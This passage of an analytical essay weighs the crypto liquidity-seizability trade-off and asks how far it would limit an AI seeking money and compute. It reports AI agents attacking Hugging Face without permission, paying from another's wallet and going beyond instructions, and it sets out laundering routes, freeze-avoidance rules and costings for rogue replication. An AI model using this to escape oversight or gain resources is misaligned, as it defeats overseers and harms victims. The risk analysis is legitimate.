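| Ether | A $184.7 million sale of futures would cost 0.51% on one exchange (October 2025) | The same as bitcoin | The same as bitcoin | Exchanges, liquidity pools and some merchants |
| Monero | $303–319 million a day (June 2026) | No issuer; exchanges can hold deposits | Hidden by default | Fewer exchanges each year, swap services and darknet markets |
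| Memecoins | $300,000 in LOBSTAR's pool (February 2026); about $500,000 for GOAT (June 2026) | Usually nobody, but some creators can block sales | Public ledger | Liquidity pools and fans |

In July 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned 134 crypto addresses linked to the militant group ISIS-K. Within hours, Tether froze its stablecoin, USDT, in 131 of them, but nobody could freeze the funds in the other three, which were Monero addresses (Kim, 2026, *US Treasury Sanctions 134 ISIS-K Wallets, Tether Freezes 131 on Tron*). The 131 wallets had received more than $1.4 million since 2023, an average of only about $11,000 each, so even small balances can be frozen once an address is listed. But their owners had already sent out more than $880,000 before the freeze.

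Memecoins don't fit the trade-off between being easy to sell and being hard to seize. They are far harder to sell than bitcoin and no harder to trace or seize. Since an asset can be both hard to sell and easy to seize, the trade-off is only plausible for the best available assets.

Developers have tried to get around the trade-off by creating new tokens. The stablecoin UST kept its price near a dollar by letting holders convert it into a sister token, LUNA, rather than relying on a company to redeem it. On May 1, 2022, the two tokens had a combined market cap of $46 billion. Li calculates that the Ethereum pools through which holders could convert them to dollars held 1.5% of that value, not counting centralized exchanges. UST lost its peg later that month.

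Another attempt was XMR1, a token meant to stand for Monero on the exchange Hyperliquid. *XMR1 Hack* (Stone, 2026) describes how someone used the account that issues XMR1 to sell about 364,000 tokens for $13.5 million on November 20, 2026. The price fell from about $500 to about $1, so the seller got roughly 7% of the tokens' value at the earlier price. The collapse didn't affect Monero itself. XMR1 gave buyers an easier place to trade, but they had to rely on an issuer again.

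### Does tracing make bitcoin easy to seize?

Bitcoin is the hard case for the claimed trade-off. On October 17, 2026, Coinbase alone had $26.26 million in bids near the market price, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase's Bitcoin Book Shows a $1.67 Million Bid-Side Lead* (2026). A holder could therefore sell $1 million of bitcoin with little effect on the price, and no company can block a bitcoin address. If the trade-off applies to bitcoin, it must be because tracing lets exchanges and the police do much of what an issuer could.

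Tracing may make people with large stolen sums more cautious. A hacker who took $270 million left it alone for two months before moving tens of millions through Tornado Cash (Barrington, *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*, 2026). A self-described white-hat hacker (someone who breaks into systems to protect them) received about 3,998 bitcoin from the Liquid Network in September 2026 and later returned 3,400. The remaining bitcoin, worth about $35 million, then went through a service that mixes many users' payments (EconoTimes, *Liquid Incident-Linked Wallets Move 598.5 Bitcoin (BTC) Through Wasabi CoinJoin*, 2026). Fear of being traced could explain the wait and the return, but neither person's reasons are known.

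Mixing services make tracing much less useful. FXStreet's *CertiK links $63M in Tornado Cash deposits to $282M wallet compromise* (2026) quotes Marwan Hachem, the head of the security firm FearsOff, who says the chance of recovery falls to "near zero" in most cases once money enters a mixer. Tornado Cash mixes ether, which has a deep market, so a thief can get some of Monero's secrecy and still sell without moving the price much. An exchange can still see that a deposit came from a mixer and refuse it.

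The checks at exchanges also have gaps. ICIJ found that suspected fraudsters had sent part of nearly $6.5 million taken from dozens of investors to a single wallet address belonging to the exchange Kyrrex. Some services let a holder avoid exchanges. After a theft in January 2026, the thief converted 818 bitcoin worth $78 million through THORChain, which trades tokens between blockchains without opening accounts. The thief still had tokens rather than money in a bank, but a holder can swap ether for USDC in a liquidity pool, and many x402 sellers require only payment in USDC.

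It is hard to know how much money must be involved before tracing matters, because cases usually become public only after someone has traced the money. Whether there are victims and whether the holder is careless seem to matter as much as the amount. Someone stole more than $20 million from a US government wallet in October 2024, and most of it came back after the FBI got in touch. Over a year later, the anonymous blockchain investigator ZachXBT saw a person move some of the funds during an online contest to show off crypto wealth, according to TRM Labs' *John Daghita aka “John/Lick” Arrested in Alleged Cryptocurrency Theft*. In a smaller case, ZachXBT traced about $667,000 from two robberies in France in April 2026. Tether then froze roughly $93,500 of USDT, or 14% of that amount, according to bitbank's *ZachXBT氏、フランスの強盗被害67万ドル相当の資金洗浄に「M1llionz」が関与と指摘*.

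Tracing therefore restores only part of the trade-off, and mainly for large stolen holdings. The Bybit thieves laundered most of their ether and bitcoin within six months, though probably at a discount, even with the whole industry watching them. An agent with $100,000 of bitcoin that nobody has reported missing could sell it at almost full price, but it would still need someone's identity documents to get the money into a bank.

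Such an agent can have most of both advantages. It could keep its savings in bitcoin and buy only a day's worth of USDC at a time. If it spent $2,475 a day, a freeze would cost it at most $2,475, not the whole $100,000. It would still be exposed to swings in bitcoin's price, and it would lose everything if someone got hold of its private key. That could happen if the key were stored on a rented server and a court ordered the server's owner to hand over the data.

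### What thieves paid to move into Monero

Several thieves have apparently bought large amounts of Monero in a hurry, and the rise in its price gives a rough idea of what that costs. Suppose their purchases raise the price by a fraction r, and it later falls back to its starting level. If the price rises steadily as they buy, they pay an average of r/2 above the starting price. If it follows the square-root law, they pay an average of 2r/3 above it. Their Monero ends up worth 1/(1 + r/2) of what they spent in the first case and 1/(1 + 2r/3) in the second.

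| Episode | Most that could have gone into Monero | Rise in Monero's price | Loss if the purchases caused the whole rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $330.7 million | 38–45% | 16–23% |
| January 2026 | about $204 million | 77% | 28–34% |
| June 2026 | about $40 million | 27–33% | 12–18% |

The link is strongest for April 2025. CoinDesk's *Monero Price Surge Likely Attributable to Large Hack* (2025) describes ZachXBT's report of a suspicious transfer of 3,520 bitcoin, which someone then swapped for Monero through several instant exchanges. DL News' *Monero’s XMR soars as suspected hacker purchases $330m* reports that the bitcoin began moving at 10:11 p.m. London time on a Sunday. Monero rose 38% that day to $317, its highest price since 2021. A researcher at the security firm Hacken told DL News that the incident was a theft.

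How much bitcoin the thief had converted by then is less certain. The $330.7 million is more than the $306.84 million Coinspeaker gives for a full day of Monero trading, so either the thief hadn't finished or the volume figure missed some of the trades. The order book can't be used to settle the question, because new sellers must have supplied most of the Monero as the price rose. Without them, at $1 million for each 2% of price, about $22 million of purchases would have produced the 45% rise.

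CoinDesk estimated that the thief could have lost as much as 20%, or $66 million, compared with buying a more liquid token. The thief may have recovered a little of this by betting on the rise. The value of outstanding Monero futures and options more than doubled to $35.1 million, about $11 million more than the price increase alone would explain. But other traders could have placed those bets, and the bets may have pushed the price up further.

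The January 2026 case is much weaker evidence. On January 10, someone tricked a victim out of 1,459 bitcoin and about 2.05 million litecoin, together worth more than $282 million, as Jaupi (2026) reports in *ZachXBT Highlights $282M Theft of Bitcoin and Litecoin in Hardware Wallet Scam*. Monero then reached a record $797.73, up from a low near $450, according to TodayOnChain. ZachXBT attributed the rise only partly to the thief.

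The thief put $78 million of the bitcoin into ether, XRP and litecoin, according to Live Bitcoin News. That leaves about $204 million that could have gone into Monero, unless some of the $78 million went there later. This amount is well below the sum in the April case, yet Monero's price rose by nearly twice as much, so other buyers probably contributed.

Others had plenty of reasons to buy Monero. The Defiant's *Is It Monero's Turn?* (2026) reports that Monero had already risen more than 30% over the weekend of the theft. The theft happened at about 11 p.m. UTC on the Saturday, so some of that rise may have come before it. Commentators who didn't yet know about the theft attributed the rise to renewed interest in privacy and upcoming improvements to Monero's software. The 28–34% loss in the table is therefore probably too high.

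In June 2026, one holder faced both a freeze and a thin market. An address received 120.2 million USDT on June 11, and its owner quickly began to split the money up. The Defiant's *Monero Jumps 30% After ZachXBT Traces $120M USDT Laundering Run* reports that Monero rose from about $330 to as much as $438, and that Tether froze $72 million the next morning. The owner lost the use of the 60% that was still in USDT. The other $48 million or so escaped the freeze, but the owner paid inflated prices for any Monero bought with it.

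At most about $40 million of the escaped money can have gone into Monero, because $8 million went to the Bitcoin and Ethereum networks. Nobody has established who owned the money or whether it was stolen. Analytics Insight's *Tether Blacklists Tron Wallet Holding $72M After Large Cross-Chain Transfers* notes that the link to Monero's price is ZachXBT's claim, and that no public analysis of the order books supports it. Le also mentions news of a Monero upgrade as a reason for people to buy. Still, CryptoSlate notes that the price spike made the laundering easy to spot, so a large purchase of Monero can be visible in its price even though Monero hides payments.

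Other thieves have since taken the same route. *Hackers Who Allegedly Took $133 Million From a French Bank* (Daodu, 2026) describes how $108.8 million left accounts at three exchanges as USDC within 21 hours. The hackers swapped it for ether, which nobody could freeze, and then for Monero. In the month before ZachXBT named the bank, Monero rose 14% while bitcoin and ether fell. Daodu doubts that the theft explains the gain, because Monero rose less than bitcoin and ether on the day of the disclosure. That is a poor test, because the hackers had already bought their Monero by then.

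Even small purchases may affect an asset's price. A researcher at the security firm SlowMist said a conversion of about $3.5 million into Monero in November 2026 may have added to the upward pressure on its price, according to EconoTimes' *Cosine Says Lighter Attack Funds May Have Added Price Pressure to Monero* (2026).

The April and June cases suggest that moving tens or hundreds of millions of dollars into Monero within about a day costs between an eighth and a quarter of the money. Most suppliers don't accept Monero, so the thief then has to sell it, which lowers its price and causes a second loss. Selling slowly would reduce that loss.

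### A rule for choosing between assets

A simple rule combines the two risks:

Expected spendable value = marked value × (1 − loss on sale) × (1 − chance of freeze)

The example below compares USDT with Monero, using assumed percentages. The 15% loss is within the estimates for April and June if selling Monero costs about as much as buying it. The 1% loss on a small sale is mostly a swap service's fee. The 1% chance of a Monero freeze covers the case where an exchange holds the deposit. The 5% chance for USDT is arbitrary.

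| Holding | Assumed loss on sale | Assumed chance of freeze | Expected spendable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 in USDT | 0.1% | 5% | $94,900 |
| $100,000 in Monero | 1% | 1% | $98,000 |
| $100 million in USDT | 0.1% | 5% | $94.9 million |
| $100 million in Monero | 15% | 1% | $84.2 million |

With these numbers, Monero is the better choice for the small holding and USDT for the large one, because only the large sale moves Monero's price much. The two are equally good if the chance of a freeze is about 2% for $100,000 or about 16% for $100 million.

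Those thresholds are more useful than the 5%, because the chance of a freeze depends heavily on the holder. An agent that earned $100,000 honestly probably faces a chance below 2%, so it would do better with USDT, which is also easier to spend. A thief with $100 million would expect a chance well above 16%. If the chance were 60%, the share that Tether froze in June, the thief's USDT would be worth $40 million on average, less than half as much as the Monero.

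Bitcoin often does better than either. Selling $100 million of it over a day should cost well under 1%, according to the square-root law. Bitcoin would then beat USDT if an exchange or the police were even one percentage point less likely to stop the sale.

The rule treats the two risks as independent, but a holder who is being pursued can often reduce one only by increasing the other. Selling Monero over several months would reduce the 15% loss but give investigators and exchanges more time to find the money. An agent that nobody is looking for can sell slowly without that added risk.

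Waiting also exposes the holder to price changes, which the rule leaves out and which can be larger than both risks. Monero reached $798 in January 2026, fell to about $330 by June 11 and recovered to $639 by early November. Someone who switched to it at the January peak to avoid a 5% chance of a freeze would have lost 59% by June.

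## How far would these limits hold back an AI that seeks resources?

In accounts of how an AI could escape human control, the AI seeks money mainly for computing power to run more working copies of a model. At late-2026 prices, the $40,000 from the LOBSTAR sale would run about one copy of a strong model for a year. The $500 million that the Future of Life Institute raised from its SHIB would run nearly 17,000 copies for a year, if enough chips were available to rent.

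### What $40,000, $1 million and $500 million would buy

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good model for the calculation because anyone can download it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3 it was matching scores that the best proprietary models had reached 93 days earlier. The gap is wider on some tests. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, reports that the model nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 at tasks in a computer terminal, but scored 31.5% on a test of rebuilding whole programs, where a commercial model scored 65.0%.

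Running the model takes a lot of memory. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after compression to four bits per parameter. A B200, one of Nvidia's recent AI chips, has 192 gigabytes of memory, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). A server with eight of them can therefore hold the compressed model, with 136 gigabytes left for the text the copies are working on.

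Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median list price of $7.99 an hour for a B200 in November 2026. Renting a server with eight B200s for a full year would cost 8 × $7.99 × 8,760 hours, or about $560,000.

A server can run several copies at once because they share the same parameters. Moonshot's own prices give a rough idea of the cost per copy. It charges $2 for every million word pieces that the model reads and $10 for every million that it writes. (AI companies call these pieces tokens, but they have nothing to do with crypto.) The estimate rests on three assumptions:

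- A copy works around the clock and writes a billion word pieces a year, about 32 a second.
- It reads ten word pieces for every one it writes.
- Moonshot's prices are close to what it costs to run the model.

Each copy then costs $10,000 for writing and $20,000 for reading, or $30,000 a year. That is about $82 a day.

| Sum | B200 hours at $7.99 | Eight-chip servers | Copies running for a year |
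|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 5,000 | One for 26 days | 1 |
| $1 million | 125,000 | Nearly two for a year | 33 |
| $500 million | 62.6 million | 893 for a year | 16,700 |

A rented server would have to run about 19 copies at once to match a cost of $30,000 per copy, which would leave about 7 gigabytes of spare memory for each. The number of copies is the least certain figure in the table because it depends on how much each copy reads. An agent that rereads long documents at every step might read 50 word pieces for each one it writes. At that rate, a copy would cost $110,000 a year, and $1 million would pay for nine copies. If each copy read only as much as it wrote, the same sum would pay for 83.

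At this scale, the gap between marked value and proceeds greatly affects how many copies an AI could run. The LOBSTAR holding was marked at about $440,000, enough to run 15 copies for a year, but the reported proceeds would pay for only one.

These would also be copies of Kimi, not necessarily of the AI that paid for them. An AI could run more copies of itself only if it had its own parameters, which the developers of the strongest models do not publish. Otherwise it would be paying to run a different model, probably a weaker one.

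### Chips have a thin market too

The third row of the table multiplies a list price by a very large quantity, which is the mistake that makes market caps misleading. Nobody has shown that a buyer could rent more than 7,000 B200s at $7.99 an hour. In Sarı's catalog for November 5, only 15% of B200 listings were marked as available, though this share counts listings rather than chips and treats listings with an unknown status as unavailable. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, compared renting a cluster in spring 2026 to "trying to buy drugs".

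The price of computing can also change quickly. Tunguz reports that the rental price of a B200 on one index rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring. An agent that held dollars throughout could have rented less than half as much computing at the end as at the start, even if the price of its tokens had not fallen.

List prices may overstate what smaller orders cost. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual rentals of the H100, an older Nvidia chip, at $2.74 an hour with a median advertised price of $3.53. If B200s rented at the same discount of about 22%, renting a server would cost roughly $435,000 a year.

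Customers who commit in advance can pay even less. The B300, a newer chip, had a median price of $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 when reserved, although the two sets of prices came from different companies. But a reservation ties the customer to one supplier, which can cut off service if it learns something it objects to. A buyer who wanted thousands of chips would probably have to negotiate a contract and need someone to sign it.

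An agent might not need a whole year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads a research nonprofit, told a Senate subcommittee that the group of AI agents that in July attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, was "about a thousand strong" (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). At $82 a day each, a thousand copies of Kimi would cost $82,000 a day. The LOBSTAR proceeds would run them for nearly 12 hours, and $1 million would run them for 12 days.

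An agent could therefore pay for a brief, large-scale operation with a small sum if it could rent about 53 servers at short notice. OpenAI's agents were probably more capable than Kimi, so this comparison is only about numbers. It still shows that the token discount limits how long an agent could run many copies more than it limits how many copies the agent could run at once.

### What sceptics and METR conclude

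Sceptics see Truth Terminal as a story about crypto rather than AI. They expect AIs to earn money online one day, but think this episode reveals little about how or when.

The wallet's record mostly supports these limits, but it covers only one chatbot in 2024 and doesn't show that a more capable AI would have trouble getting money.

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analyzed "rogue replication", in which AI agents outside human control earn money, acquire computing power and run more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to this, even though AIs have no legal standing. By one of its estimates, agents would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they won 5% of the market in business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and persuades a company to send money.

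At $30,000 a copy, $200 million would pay to run about 6,700 copies of Kimi for a year. Victims would pay in ordinary money, so the sum wouldn't be reduced by the price impact of selling tokens. But for a 5% share of the market to be worth $200 million, victims must lose at least $4 billion a year in total. The estimate values a 5% share but doesn't show that agents could win one against human criminals and the banks that try to stop them.

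METR nevertheless gave rogue replication lower priority than other threats, and there are good arguments for that ranking. Most adults could rent a server, so an AI that can do it isn't necessarily capable of much harm. Rogue agents would also have far less computing power than the leading AI companies. Kokotajlo expects that companies that automate their research will have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. That means at least 200,000 agents, about twelve times as many as $500 million would pay to run for a year. An AI inside such a company may also already have access to computers and sensitive systems without having to buy anything.

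The main counterargument is that a group of rogue agents would have no employees. Authorities can find and question the staff of a human project, and a project without enough skilled workers makes slow progress. Agents that could do research themselves would avoid both problems.

METR's more recent work concentrates on AI companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes an assessment of the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally early that year. The assessment concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

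The same assessment found that agents could finish some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. They routinely went beyond their instructions in order to complete hard tasks. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

This evidence doesn't directly show what an agent could sustain with its own money. The agents METR studied would have been using their employer's chips, so they didn't need their own money, and the company could switch the chips off. An agent renting chips from dozens of suppliers would be harder to shut down all at once, but it would have to keep paying them.

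The assessment is probably also out of date. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. The finding about what agents could not hide is therefore best read as describing the models of early 2026.

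### Which limits would a more able AI loosen?

Limits that depend on the AI's lack of skill will weaken as models improve, but limits that depend on other people's money or on institutions may last longer.

| Limit | Would greater ability loosen it? |
|---|---|
| Money already on offer for a token | No |
| Losses from badly timed or badly routed sales | Slightly |
| Number of new buyers | Yes, through persuasion |
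| Control of the private key | Partly, if people come to trust the AI with it |
| Identity checks | Yes, unless the checks improve as well |
| Freezes | Partly, because they depend on someone noticing |
| Chips available to rent | No, at least in the short run |

Even the most skilled trader can't take more out of a pool than its buyers have put in. The roughly $150,000 in LOBSTAR's pool would pay to run at most five copies of Kimi for a year.

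Greater ability would probably matter most in persuasion, which can bring in new buyers. The people behind the Trump token took in about $350 million within two months, enough to run nearly 12,000 copies of the AI for a year.

Persuasive ability might raise less money once it became common, though. If many AIs were promoting tokens, they would compete for the same buyers, and each one's income would depend on how persuasive it was compared with the others. Truth Terminal also benefited from novelty, which later bots can't easily repeat. And buyers who lose money may be harder to persuade the next time.

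Whether an AI controls the key depends on what people decide as well as on what the AI can do. Developers already give some agents a wallet with an allowance, and will probably increase the allowances as agents become more reliable. This limit may therefore loosen even if no AI tries to loosen it.

Identity checks and freezes depend on institutions, which can change. Newer models may pass checks that stopped older ones, but exchanges and cloud companies can also use better models to look for suspicious customers. It isn't clear whether better models would help the AI or these companies more. The authorities would have to persuade all the important suppliers to improve their checks, because an AI needs to find only one with weak checks.

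An AI's abilities help it more in avoiding a freeze than in overcoming one, because skill at trading or persuasion doesn't unblock an address. People would have little reason to report an AI that served its customers well and harmed nobody, or one that was good at concealing harm. METR's finding that agents were weak at stealth suggests that an AI good at concealing harm was still unlikely in early 2026.

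Some evidence suggests that AI models are currently held back largely by their lack of ability. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and training. The review covers many kinds of harm besides gathering money, but if the same pattern holds for money, an AI's difficulty in passing identity checks or staying hidden would offer only temporary protection.

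### The charge of false reassurance

Evidence that thin markets make a memecoin fortune worth much less than reported could make people feel safer than they should, because an AI can also get resources without memecoins. It might earn dollars, rely on people willing to help, or use computing power it never bought.

Income from work could matter more than any windfall. A copy of Kimi that costs $30,000 a year costs about $3.40 an hour. If someone will pay more than that for its work, the surplus can help pay for another copy. If the copies earn twice what they cost and spend the surplus on more copies every month, their number doubles each month, and one copy becomes a thousand in ten months. If they earn only 10% more than they cost, reaching a thousand takes about six years.

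In the first case, an agent that began with 33 copies instead of one would reach a thousand about five months sooner. At a 10% margin, it would get there three years sooner. Wealth in tokens therefore helps most when an agent's business is barely profitable. For an agent that could earn well, a 91% loss on a sale like LOBSTAR's would be a modest setback.

Real growth would slow as the copies ran out of customers or began to undercut one another. The records of x402, the payment system for software, also show little sign of such earnings so far. But x402 is a small market, and an agent with a human partner could work for ordinary clients and take payment through a bank.

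Willing helpers can also make the token discount irrelevant. An employee who lets an agent use a company's servers gives it computing power with no sale, exchange or identity check.

The third possibility is computing power that someone else has paid for. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credits. GajShield, a security company, puts the value of the credits at about 600,000, presumably in dollars. METR describes the attackers only as external actors and does not attribute the theft to an AI.

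For $600,000, a buyer could run 20 copies of Kimi for a year. By Hodge's highest estimate, agents spend $11,000 a month through x402, so the stolen credits were also worth more than four years of that spending. Whoever took the credits didn't have to sell anything before using them.

OpenAI's research model did something similar on a test network when it paid a fee from someone else's wallet. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems without authorization are a more serious example. None of these cases involved selling a token, so the objection is correct on its main point. A low spendable value is evidence of how much a particular fortune can buy, but only weak evidence of how much an AI could get by all available means.

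### What stands in the way of the other routes

Those who find the limits more reassuring can reply that each of these routes has its own obstacles. An AI that earns dollars needs customers who keep paying and someone who can receive the money. If it earns the money by fraud, its victims have good reason to complain. Honest work probably meets the fewest obstacles, since a client who only wants a working program might not care who wrote it. But it also does the least harm until the AI spends the money.

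Helpers can refuse, and what they can provide is limited. An employee can lend an agent only the servers that the employee can access, and large unexplained use may show up in the company's bills.

The owner of stolen computing power can cut it off. METR's attackers had a large but finite supply of credits, and METR treated the theft as a near miss and spent more on security, which made another theft harder. In May, attackers, perhaps the same ones, probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake, but they failed. This is only one organization's experience, and METR is more alert to such risks than most, so it can't show how well others would respond.

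Exposure can also affect people who had nothing to do with the original mistake. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 over the Hugging Face incident. The group wants a California court to bar the company and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

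At the Senate subcommittee hearing the next day, chairman Josh Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Such a rule would give companies a reason to watch for agents using computers without permission, even if no money changed hands.

So far, though, exposure has mostly led to argument. The lawsuit and hearing came more than two months after the attack, enough time for a thousand agents to do a lot, and the senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead. The reply therefore depends on how people use the time that a limit gains them.

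If an agent's copies double every month and a freeze stops their growth for two months, the agent will have only a quarter as many copies at any later date as it would have had without the freeze. If the copies grow by 10% a month, it will have 17% fewer. In both cases the agent reaches any given size two months later, but the delay prevents many more copies from running when growth is fast, which is also when investigators most need the time.

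Delay helps less if nobody knows there is anything to investigate. METR's conclusion about large rogue deployments assumed that the company was actively looking for them. An honest-seeming agent that rents two servers may attract no attention, and $1 million would support it for most of a year. Even an otherwise capable agent would be easier to notice if it tried to get 893 servers, because it would have to deal with sales staff, compete with AI companies for scarce chips, and make payments large enough to interest a bank or a stablecoin issuer.

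All of these routes also lead to computers that someone owns. A cloud company can switch off a server without selling a token, recovering a private key or settling who owned the money that paid for it, but it must know which server to switch off and be willing to lose a paying customer. An agent could buy its own chips instead, but it would then need a building, electricity and people to maintain the chips.
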